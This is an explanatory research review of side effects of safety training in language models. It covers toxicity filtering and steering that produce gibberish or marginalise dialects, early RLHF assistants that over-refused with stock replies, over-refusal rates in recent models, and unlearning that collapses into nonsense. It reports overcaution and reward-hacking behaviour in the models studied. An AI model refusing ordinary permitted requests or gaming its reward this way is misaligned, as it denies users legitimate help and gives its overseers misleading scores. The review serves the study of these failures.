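The classifier's errors are the likely cause. Perspective API gave the African-American English tweets an average score of 0.36 and the White-aligned ones 0.26. It also gives higher scores to text that contains words for minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such continuations from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. A filter built on such a classifier removes friendly and neutral text about these groups along with the abuse.

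Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tested four methods: fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations, PPLM, and GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in White-aligned English by 2.1, and of harmless tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3. Without GeDi, tweets in African-American English had about three times the perplexity of their White-aligned equivalents, and at the highest GeDi strength plotted, they had almost 400 times the perplexity.

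Those figures measure only how well the models predict existing tweets. To test the models' own writing, Xu and colleagues had crowd workers compare 30-token continuations from the modified models with those from the unmodified GPT-2. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less on topic. The annotators also rated the continuations from every method except fine-tuning as less fluent. All the methods did worse after prompts in African-American English, especially at staying on topic.

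One such prompt was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued it with the gibberish "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The fine-tuned model wrote readable text about being in one's 60s and having a husband, which had nothing to do with the prompt. The main damage in both studies was lost coverage of topics and dialects, but some of the text in this study was also nonsense.

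The two groups of raters may have disagreed about quality partly because the researchers questioned them differently. Welbl and colleagues asked raters to grade each continuation yes, somewhat or no, and nearly all the continuations got the top grade. Xu and colleagues asked raters to choose the better of two continuations, which can reveal much smaller differences. They also trained their methods on comments from news sites but tested them on tweets, and they attribute some of the decline to that mismatch.

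### Training directly against the score

Unlike the methods above, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward the model for low toxicity. Their model was the smallest version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). They trained their classifier to recognise both toxicity and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, so that it would be less likely to mistake a mention for an insult. The reward included a KL penalty, and the program adjusted the penalty's weight during training to aim for a divergence of 18 nats.

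With 20 continuations per prompt, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.70 to 0.04 on toxic prompts and from 0.23 to 0.005 on the others. To check for side effects, the researchers calculated perplexity on prompts about particular groups. It rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion, but changed by less than 10% for the six other groups and fell for four of them. The rise for religion, about a third, is much smaller than gibberish would produce. It may also be unreliable, because the paper lists the same starting value, 71.18, for prompts about religion and prompts about women, which could be a copying error.

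Faal and colleagues then repeated the training without the KL penalty and printed the model's continuations of five prompts. After "Two Asian girls are talking about", the model wrote "success, the government said today" and soon began repeating the fragment "cour". After "I see a Black woman with", it wrote "a positive influence on" and then repeated "the relationship with". Four of the five continuations ended in a loop, and the fifth was incoherent. Three of the five contained stock phrases from news reports, such as "the report said". With the penalty, the model continued the same prompts in readable if slightly odd English, such as "a large family. I know many of her members."

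This is the most direct evidence in these studies that training for low toxicity can turn a model's text into nonsense, and that an anchor can prevent it. But the evidence is only five examples, printed without their rewards or a count of how often the loops occurred. The loops may have scored better than readable text, or scored no worse and appeared because nothing discouraged them.

The small experiment in which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* used a classifier's logit as the reward also had no KL penalty. The researchers trained DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a", and the model wrote at most two tokens. The repetitive outputs quoted earlier, "member member" and "contributor contributor", fit this setup, since they are neutral words that a toxicity classifier is unlikely to penalise.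 However, an output of two tokens could carry little meaning even without this tuning.

The researchers limited outputs to two tokens so that they could calculate the exact total probability of bad outputs, which they defined with a list of mostly swear words. They wanted to study rare failures. Reinforcement learning works from sampled outputs, so it corrects bad outputs less often as they become rarer, and progress stalls. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward outputs and then lowers their probability in the main model. In the two-token experiment, RePULSe reduced the probability of bad outputs far below the level at which ordinary reinforcement learning stalled, with almost no difference in average reward.

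Larger experiments, on chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, did show a trade-off when using general reward models and a KL penalty. Among the best settings of each method, those that produced fewer bad outputs had a lower average reward after subtracting the penalty. RePULSe improved the trade-off but didn't remove it.

The researchers counted a reply as bad only if its reward was below −5 in one experiment, where rewards ran from about −7 to 7, and below −7 in the other, where they ran from about −10 to 10. They set the limits this low partly because nonsense and irrelevant text typically received low rewards, but not that low. A model that replaced its worst replies with gibberish would therefore have fewer replies counted as bad, and the problem would show only in its average reward.

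### Increasing the strength step by step

The experiments so far mostly compare one or two levels of pressure. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested many levels, using steering instead of training against a score. Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one token to another, and models of the size they used have about a thousand. The researchers selected the heads that seemed most responsible for toxic text. While the model wrote, they added to each selected head's output the average difference between its activations on non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences, multiplied by a strength.

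A classifier called Detoxify scored the results for toxicity, from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded fluency as 0 for gibberish, 1 for awkward or unclear text and 2 for fluent text. These are the averages for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on prompts from two collections of toxic sentences, ParaDetox and Implicit Hate:

| Heads | Strength | ParaDetox: toxicity | ParaDetox: fluency | Implicit Hate: toxicity | Implicit Hate: fluency |
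|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 1.47 | 0.299 | 1.40 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 1.28 | 0.263 | 1.44 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.298 | 1.24 | 0.196 | 0.77 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 1.37 | 0.214 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 0.79 | 0.124 | 0.57 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 1.28 | 0.145 | 1.22 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.45 | 0.099 | 0.31 |

On ParaDetox, fluency broke down only at the two most aggressive settings. On Implicit Hate, it had already broken down with 18 heads at strength 10, which reduced toxicity by only about a third. The strength applied to each head seems to have harmed fluency more than the number of heads did. On Implicit Hate, steering 72 heads at strength 5 reduced toxicity more than steering 18 heads at strength 10, and the text was much more readable.

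Other models had different limits. With 18 heads on ParaDetox, raising the strength from 2 to 5 lowered Mistral 7B's toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 but also lowered its fluency from 1.79 to 0.30. Qwen 7B stayed fluent even with 72 heads at strength 10, but its toxicity barely changed. Across all four models in the ParaDetox comparison, only two settings brought average toxicity below 0.2, and both had fluency below 0.5, so choosing a setting by toxicity score alone would have meant choosing one that produced gibberish.

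The milder settings did less damage. Two of the researchers rated Llama's outputs for 60 prompts without knowing which version had produced each one. With 36 heads at strength 5, fluency fell only from 1.89 to 1.79, while toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184. But even this setting reduced Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with toxicity, from 51.4% to 46.7%, and doubling the strength reduced it to 40.6%.

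### How much pressure it takes

There is no common threshold, because methods measure strength in different units and models degrade at different strengths. A steering strength of 5 was mild for Llama but severely damaging for Mistral with 18 heads. Even the recommended strength can be too high. GeDi's default of 30 gave nearly infinite perplexities in tests by Xu and colleagues, who used 0.3 instead.

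A model can reach a very low toxicity score without writing nonsense. Welbl and colleagues reduced the probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01 with almost no change in the quality ratings, and Faal and colleagues reached 0.005 while their printed examples stayed readable. Both methods kept the model close to ordinary writing. The text became incoherent when researchers removed the KL penalty or made large, unconstrained changes to the model's activations. The missing experiment is a long training run on a modern chat model, with a toxicity score as the only reward, several strengths of KL penalty, and people reading the replies at each strength.

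## Why do models trained to be harmless become evasive?

Unlike most of the models in the toxicity experiments, a chat assistant answers requests, so it can also decline them. Some of the first assistants trained to be harmless declined far too often. The best-documented case is in two papers Anthropic published in 2022. The assistants in the first paper gave the same cautious reply to almost anything sensitive. The training method in the second paper removed most of this evasion, but assistants trained with it for too long used stock phrases instead.

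### The assistant that recommended therapy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices. The workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked one. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then treated the other reply as the better one in training.

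The first round of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on both and used its scores for reinforcement learning. Early in the project, many of the resulting assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive message. A user who expressed any displeasure might be advised to seek therapy. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

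They reached this conclusion by regularly scoring the assistant's replies to new prompts of both kinds during one training run, and comparing these scores with those of the replies in the crowdworkers' data. The helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the data. The harmlessness scores climbed to the upper edge of that range, where the reward model had few training examples and its scores were less reliable. This evidence is indirect because it consists of scores rather than counts of evasive replies, but it fits what the researchers saw in the assistants' replies.

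### Why refusing scored so well

A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earned a very good score on a hostile prompt. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to use it, because the same sentence answers all of them. Being helpful takes longer to learn because it requires a different reply each time. Collecting more harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, because a model can hardly improve on refusing if refusing is the least harmful thing it can do.

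The researchers wanted more than a bare refusal. They describe a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. (Safe-completion training, discussed later, also tries to reward more than refusal.) Their data contained few such replies. The reply that a worker picked became part of the conversation, so each hostile conversation got steadily worse, and after the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply looks like. The data showed models what to avoid but not what to do instead, which makes this half of the training close to a suppression objective.

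The researchers collected the data this way partly because they wanted workers to explore the models' weaknesses fully. Another reason was that, in early versions of the experiment, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, and made mistakes.

Refusals did not score well on every prompt. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The better reply was an apology for not knowing, and the worse one was a confident explanation with the wrong number of electors. The project's reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. This suggests that evasion was rewarded mainly on prompts that looked hostile, and that the therapy advice spread because the assistants responded to mildly sensitive messages as they did to hostile ones.

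The researchers used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which reduced the evasiveness but did not eliminate it. When asked who the most beautiful person is, a later assistant replied that it was just an AI with no opinion on beauty. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it began with a similar disclaimer but then described US law and public opinion. The researchers could produce extremely avoidant assistants, or ones that nearly always engaged, by changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

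### Why the result was evasion and not gibberish

The KL penalty was too small to have kept these assistants readable. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. With a 0.1-point gap between two replies, people would be expected to prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

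The starting point probably mattered more. Reinforcement learning began with a model that already behaved like an assistant, because the researchers had trained it to reply as if it had just read sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its replies would often have included polite refusals but rarely, if ever, garbled text, so training could reinforce the refusals from the first step.

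The relation between reward and divergence is consistent with this explanation. For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Bai and colleagues point out that selecting the best of several replies from the original model gives a similar curve. They conjecture that training in this range mainly makes a model concentrate on behaviours it already has.

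The size of the divergence also rules out some kinds of gibberish. Suppose a model always printed the same long garbled string, and the reference model gave that string a probability of $e^{-1000}$. The divergence would be 1,000 nats, ten times the usual limit in these runs. Short gibberish would still fit under that limit.

However, a model had little to gain from searching for high-scoring gibberish, because refusals already scored near the top on hostile prompts. Workers had repeatedly chosen against harmful replies, which favoured refusals. Zhang and colleagues used a purpose-built search to find their gibberish. The model that Faal and colleagues trained without a KL penalty did fall into loops, but its reward didn't include human comparisons of helpfulness, and it was completing sentences, where a refusal would not have been a natural continuation.

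### Rewarding explanations instead

Eight months later, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues tried to make the assistant less evasive. They reported that their earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

They blamed the crowdworkers' choices, which had rewarded evasiveness. Their description of the old instructions doesn't quite match the first paper. According to the main text, workers picked the more harmless reply, but a footnote mentions picking the more harmful one. A refusal would beat a harmful answer under either instruction.

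The new method replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's judgments, guided by written principles. It had two stages:

1. A helpful model answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answers according to one of the principles and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, which gave it examples of what to say instead of the harmful reply.
2. Another model compared pairs of replies according to a principle, such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and then used it for reinforcement learning.

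They also changed the instructions for crowdworkers judging the finished assistants. If two replies were equally harmless, crowdworkers were to prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of assistants trained the old way fell late in training. The researchers suspect that these assistants were becoming increasingly evasive.

A separate measurement supports them. They had trained a model to predict how harmful a conversation was on a scale from 0 to 4, and by this measure the old kind of assistant kept getting less harmful even as the workers' ratings of it fell. The rating of an assistant trained only to be helpful also fell, but its predicted harmfulness rose, probably because it became more willing to help with dangerous tasks.

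The new assistants were almost never evasive. But when the researchers trained them for too long, some became too harsh in response to harmful prompts, and some added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant said no and gave good reasons, but then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers recognised this as over-optimisation. A kind phrase that fits almost any conversation can raise the score a little each time, as an all-purpose refusal did before.

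"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes several remedies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory replies. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle throughout.

The other remedies made the training labels less extreme. If the judging model gave reply A a 70% chance of being better, the researchers used 0.7 as the label instead of rounding it to 1. This didn't work when the judging model reasoned before answering, because its reasoning usually committed it to one reply and pushed the probability close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more.

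These limits shrink the score gap that the reward model learns between two replies. A label with probability $p$ trains it towards a gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 4.6 for a label of 99% but only 0.41 for a label of 60%, so the potential extra reward for an extreme reply is much smaller. The researchers present these remedies as qualitative improvements, and did not measure how much each one reduced the stock phrases.

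### What reward models learn from the same data

Developers still use the comparisons from the first Anthropic project. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that people download the public dataset more than 28,000 times a month and that developers have trained over 500 publicly available reward models on it. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models, some on the helpfulness comparisons, some on the harmlessness comparisons and some on both.

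They tested these models on pairs of replies where one is known to be better. Some pairs came from XSTest, a set of prompts that includes both unsafe requests and safe ones that merely sound unsafe. The harmlessness-only models chose correctly 98.7% of the time when the better reply was a refusal, but only 5.8% of the time when it was an answer, far below the 50% expected by chance. These models preferred refusals in nearly every case, so an assistant trained against them would earn little reward for answering even the safe prompts.

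Bai and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind. Training on both kinds helps, but it seems to preserve correct judgements in favour of refusing better than those in favour of answering. Tanwar and Atanasova looked at the XSTest pairs that at least one model trained on a single kind had judged correctly. The model trained on both kinds also correctly judged 86% of these pairs where refusing was right and 68% where answering was right.

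Harmlessness training also had an apparent benefit. On one test in which the worse reply looks more impressive, the harmlessness-only models scored the better reply higher 74% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness-only models and 21% for the mixed ones. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as evidence that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool. But the harmlessness-only models may simply have scored the less impressive reply higher. That would also explain why they were right only 16% of the time on a test of ordinary helpfulness, where the mixed models reached 94%.

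The conflict was also visible inside the networks. The researchers identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation for each goal, and nearly half were the same for both. Copying the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed one shifted its behaviour in one direction, while copying them from a harmlessness-only model shifted it in the other.

The conflict may be weaker in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Tanwar and Atanasova tested only small models and did not train any assistants against them.

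Evasion may also be harder to detect than other results of over-optimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, which lists overly cautious replies as a form of reward hacking, proposes a test based on a reward model's internal representation of each reply. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, replies that exploited the reward model were clear outliers compared with the starting model's replies. But if the starting model already refused some requests, a needless refusal might look normal by this test. The problem would be how often refusals occurred, which examining replies one at a time can't show.

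### How often current models refuse needlessly

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on public collections of prompts in August 2026. Two judge models had to agree that a reply was a refusal before it counted. These are the percentages of prompts refused on three collections whose makers labelled the prompts harmless:

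| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

These models no longer have much trouble with the older XSTest, but they do with the other two collections, so over-refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a rate of only 0.09% on the company's own harmless but sensitive prompts. A year earlier, the *Claude 4.1 System Card* gave 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1. The company updates its tests, so these figures do not show a trend.

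Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model. The table includes only refusals that the model wrote, but the classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5. Across all of Jordan's 7,664 prompts, some of which were harmful or controversial, the classifier blocked 794 and the model refused 790. Retraining the model to be less cautious would not change how many prompts the classifier blocks.

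Developers still face a trade-off between preventing harmful replies and answering legitimate requests. Anthropic gives Opus 5 standing instructions in its Claude app, including safety guidance. It reports that Opus 5 replied harmlessly to 96.3% of harmful requests without these instructions and 98.5% in the app, but refused harmless requests more often in the app (0.47%, compared with 0.09%). Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones too.

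Comparisons between models conflict on how general this trade-off is. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and over-refusal. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests.

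The two studies used different models, prompts and statistics, which may explain the disagreement. The individual results in the second study show that frequent refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with only 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused harmless prompts, but complied harmfully with 29.7% of the toxic ones.

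In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in biology. They gave 19 models matched sets of protein-design prompts that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also scored how well each model told safe prompts from risky ones by subtracting the share of safe prompts it refused from the share of risky prompts it refused, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting risky prompts.

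Models refuse harmless prompts more often on some subjects than on others. *SSP-Bench* found average refusal rates of 16.3% for harmless prompts about hate and discrimination and 13.3% for sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% for illegal activities. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's examples, a user wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. The toxicity filters of 2021 similarly mistook mentions of minority groups for signs of abuse.

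### When a refusal is worth its cost

Some refusals are right, and a developer may reasonably accept some needless ones to prevent a serious harm. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the people sending a request would use the answer to do harm, and that each such harm is $H$ times as bad as one honest user losing an answer. Refusing everyone is then better when $pH$ is greater than $1-p$, or

$$p>\frac{1}{1+H}.$$

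If $H$ is 1,000, refusing is better once more than about one sender in 1,000 is dangerous. If $H$ is a million, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, the threshold falls to about one in a million. $H$ should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small for the question about cleaning products.

Anthropic made this kind of choice when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate work would be passed on too. Anthropic expects this to happen less often as testing continues. Users whose requests are passed on still get an answer,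 so they lose less than they would if the model refused.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the choice. He thinks that for users who trigger the safeguards about 5% of the time, the only realistic alternative was the weaker model, because a version of Fable 5 with far fewer false alarms was not available. He still wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%, but he understands why it prioritises avoiding missed harms.

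This argument justifies refusing, but not necessarily with a stock phrase. An explanation is usually more useful to an honest user, though it can also help a dishonest one. Anthropic found that Opus 5 explained its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8 did, and counted this as an improvement. But when Opus 5 declined to help coordinate fake social media posts, it sometimes explained so much that the user could have learned how platforms detect such posts.

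## Why does pushing down the probability of bad text end in gibberish?

The evasive assistants learned from pairs of replies, so their training could always favour the better one. Developers can also train a model using only examples of what it should not write. Researchers do this most often in unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same.

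The simplest way to make bad text less probable is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make example text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them in the opposite direction, using the bad text as the example. This often leads to gibberish, even though the model writes no replies during this training for a scorer to rate. The gibberish therefore can't result from getting a better score, as it did in the four-reply example.

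### One step against one token

For each token that could come next, the model calculates a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss on an unwanted token $u$ is $-\ln p_u$, which grows as the token becomes less probable. Gradient ascent raises this loss. Differentiating it with respect to each logit shows how a step of size $\eta$ changes them:

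$$\Delta z_u=-\eta\,(1-p_u),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i.$$

The unwanted token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the first is unwanted, and $\eta$ is 4. In the first step its logit falls by 1.6, while the others rise by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. Repeating the step gives these probabilities:

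| | Unwanted token | Second | Third | Fourth | Loss on unwanted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| 1 step | 12% | 67% | 15% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2 steps | 0.03% | 97% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 8.0 |
| 3 steps | 0.00001% | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 15.8 |

The second token gains the most probability. It would have had 55% after the first step if the freed probability had been shared out in proportion, but it gets 67%, and by the third step it has nearly all the probability. So gradient ascent first favours the next most likely token. In a well-trained model that token usually makes sense, and it may well be a synonym of the unwanted one.

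Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this concentration the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It is most surprising when the unwanted token is already rare. If the same step pushes down the 5% token instead, the leading token rises from 60% to 89% and the second falls from 25% to 9%, although the training example involved neither. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, explains that pushing down a token with negligible probability lowers the probability of nearly all tokens except the most likely one.

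The effect is not limited to unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that preference training and GRPO use the same kind of negative update. But those methods also raise the probability of better replies.

### Why the collapse follows

Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds, because a step that raises a token's probability $p$ changes its logit by $\eta(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent has the same factor, but it drives $p$ towards zero, so the steps grow towards their full size of $\eta$. In the example, the unwanted token's logit falls by 1.6 in the first step, 3.5 in the second and about 4 in every later one. The loss has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point and keeps lowering the logit at the same rate even when the token's probability is below one in a million.

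*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) identifies the unbounded loss as a main cause of what it calls catastrophic collapse, and proposes a bounded loss instead. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) reaches a similar diagnosis by looking at how much weight each token gets in the gradient. The gradient of $\ln p$, where $p$ is a token's probability, is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so tokens that the model has already unlearned get extra weight.

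A language model calculates all its logits from the same weights, so a change made for one prompt also affects others. If each prompt had its own logits, endless updates would do little damage, because the model would go on writing the second token. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a very simple classifier to show how the updates keep their size. In it, each token's logit is the product of a list of weights and a list of numbers describing the prompt.

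Damage can also spread between prompts in the same classifier. Suppose two prompts have descriptions that overlap by 0.1, on a scale where identical descriptions overlap by 1. A late step that raises the second token's logit by 4 on the first prompt then raises it by 0.4 on the other. Twenty such steps raise it by 8 on the other prompt, where the token may make no sense, and multiply its odds against an uninvolved token by about 3,000. A real network is far more complicated, but it also uses the same weights for different prompts.

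Harmful text consists largely of ordinary words. Gradient ascent usually lowers the probability of every token in an unwanted answer, including "the", "you" and the full stops, so it also suppresses some of the grammar that any answer needs. Each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so one misplaced word can make the following ones worse.

Researchers have observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers can also train a comparison model without the ones to be removed. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors, the model's usefulness on other material quickly dropped to zero. On questions about the removed authors, the model briefly became more like the comparison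 model and then less like it. Its answers turned to gibberish as it moved further from its starting point.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, followed the two stages more directly. They sampled alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood and tracked their probabilities during training. Under gradient ascent, the probabilities of the most likely alternatives rose at first, as the softmax calculation predicts, and later collapsed. These alternatives were the closest in meaning to the original answers, so stopping in the first stage can leave the unwanted content in place. For example, one model originally explained that an author writes in English "to reach a global audience", and after training with a bounded loss it still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

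Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the side effects of each update by comparing its direction with the direction that would improve the model's predictions on other material. In a run of about 60 steps on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the estimated harm to other material rose and fell with the harm to the forget set and was about as large. The harm peaked between steps 20 and 40. It was larger in the layers near the input, which the researchers associate with general knowledge, than in the middle and deep layers. When the amount of unlearning was well controlled, even plain gradient ascent could do more to remove the target than to damage the rest, but it is difficult to know when to stop.

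### The case for accepting nonsense

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied gradient ascent to harmful replies and accepted from the start that the result might be nonsense. They had in mind developers who can't afford to pay people to write good answers or to run a full reinforcement learning pipeline, but who can collect bad answers cheaply from user reports and red teaming. With only bad answers to learn from, a model has no information about what a good one looks like, so the researchers expected at best a harmless reply, such as an irrelevant remark or a meaningless string.

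They also argue that stopping harm should come first when resources are short. They suggest that one harmful answer among hundreds can destroy a user's trust, and that good answers afterwards may not restore it. On this view, a blank reply to a request for help with a crime is a success.

A blank reply is reasonable for a request that nobody should answer. But the harmful prompts also include "What happens when you die?" and a question about whether it is acceptable to record someone outside their home. The data pairs these prompts with bad answers, but both have good ones, so if the reply is blank, the user misses a useful answer, just as with the question about cleaning products.

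Their method combined three losses. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, each step was

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\epsilon_1\nabla L_{\text{forget}}-\epsilon_2\nabla L_{\text{random}}-\epsilon_3\nabla L_{\text{normal}},$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the weights and each $\epsilon$ sets the strength of one part:

- **Forget.** This part is gradient ascent on the harmful answers.
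- **Random mismatch.** This part trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with answers taken from unrelated, ordinary questions.
- **Normal.** This part penalises KL divergence from the original model on ordinary questions.

Yao and colleagues note that a model can stop producing an unwanted answer either by losing the unwanted content or by losing its general ability to write coherently. The random answers are irrelevant but grammatical, so training on them should make the second outcome less likely. The KL penalty covers only ordinary questions, so on harmful prompts the random answers are the only part of the objective that favours readable text.

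### Too little training, then too much

In early tests on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent directly. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, a probability of no more than about 1 in $10^{26}$. The model still gave offensive replies to all three harmful prompts shown in the paper. After about 1,000 batches, it answered all three with only whitespace.

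The researchers conclude that the loss is a poor guide to whether unlearning has worked. The softmax calculation suggests that pushing down one harmful answer moves its probability to the likeliest alternatives, some of which are also harmful in a model that has learned many harmful answers. The researchers therefore recommend training for three to five times as many batches after the loss has become abnormally high. During this extra training, the original answers are already improbable, and the updates are the kind that cause replies to collapse into gibberish.

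In one failed run, after about 1,000 batches, the model produced strings such as "httpsbleacherbleacherin" in response to harmful prompts, but it also failed on ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the heading "Answer" over and over. Another reply identified somebody called Aldrich as President Lyndon B. Johnson. A third, about China, was readable but wrong. Ordinary training on the ordinary questions did not preserve the model's answers to them well enough, so the final method uses the KL penalty.

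The main experiment tested the final method on three pretrained models. The gradient ascent rows in this table include the KL penalty but not the random answers. A moderation model judged which replies were harmful. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the replies. The last column is a reward model's average score for answers to ordinary questions, and higher is better.

| Model | Version | Harmful replies | Diversity | Reward on ordinary questions |
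|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Original | 47% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| | With random answers | 6% | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | Original | 52.5% | 0.823 | −3.61 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 | −3.28 |
| | With random answers | 3% | 0.275 | −2.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 54% | 0.355 | −3.34 |
| | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.953 | −4.25 |
| | With random answers | 1% | 0.240 | −3.44 |

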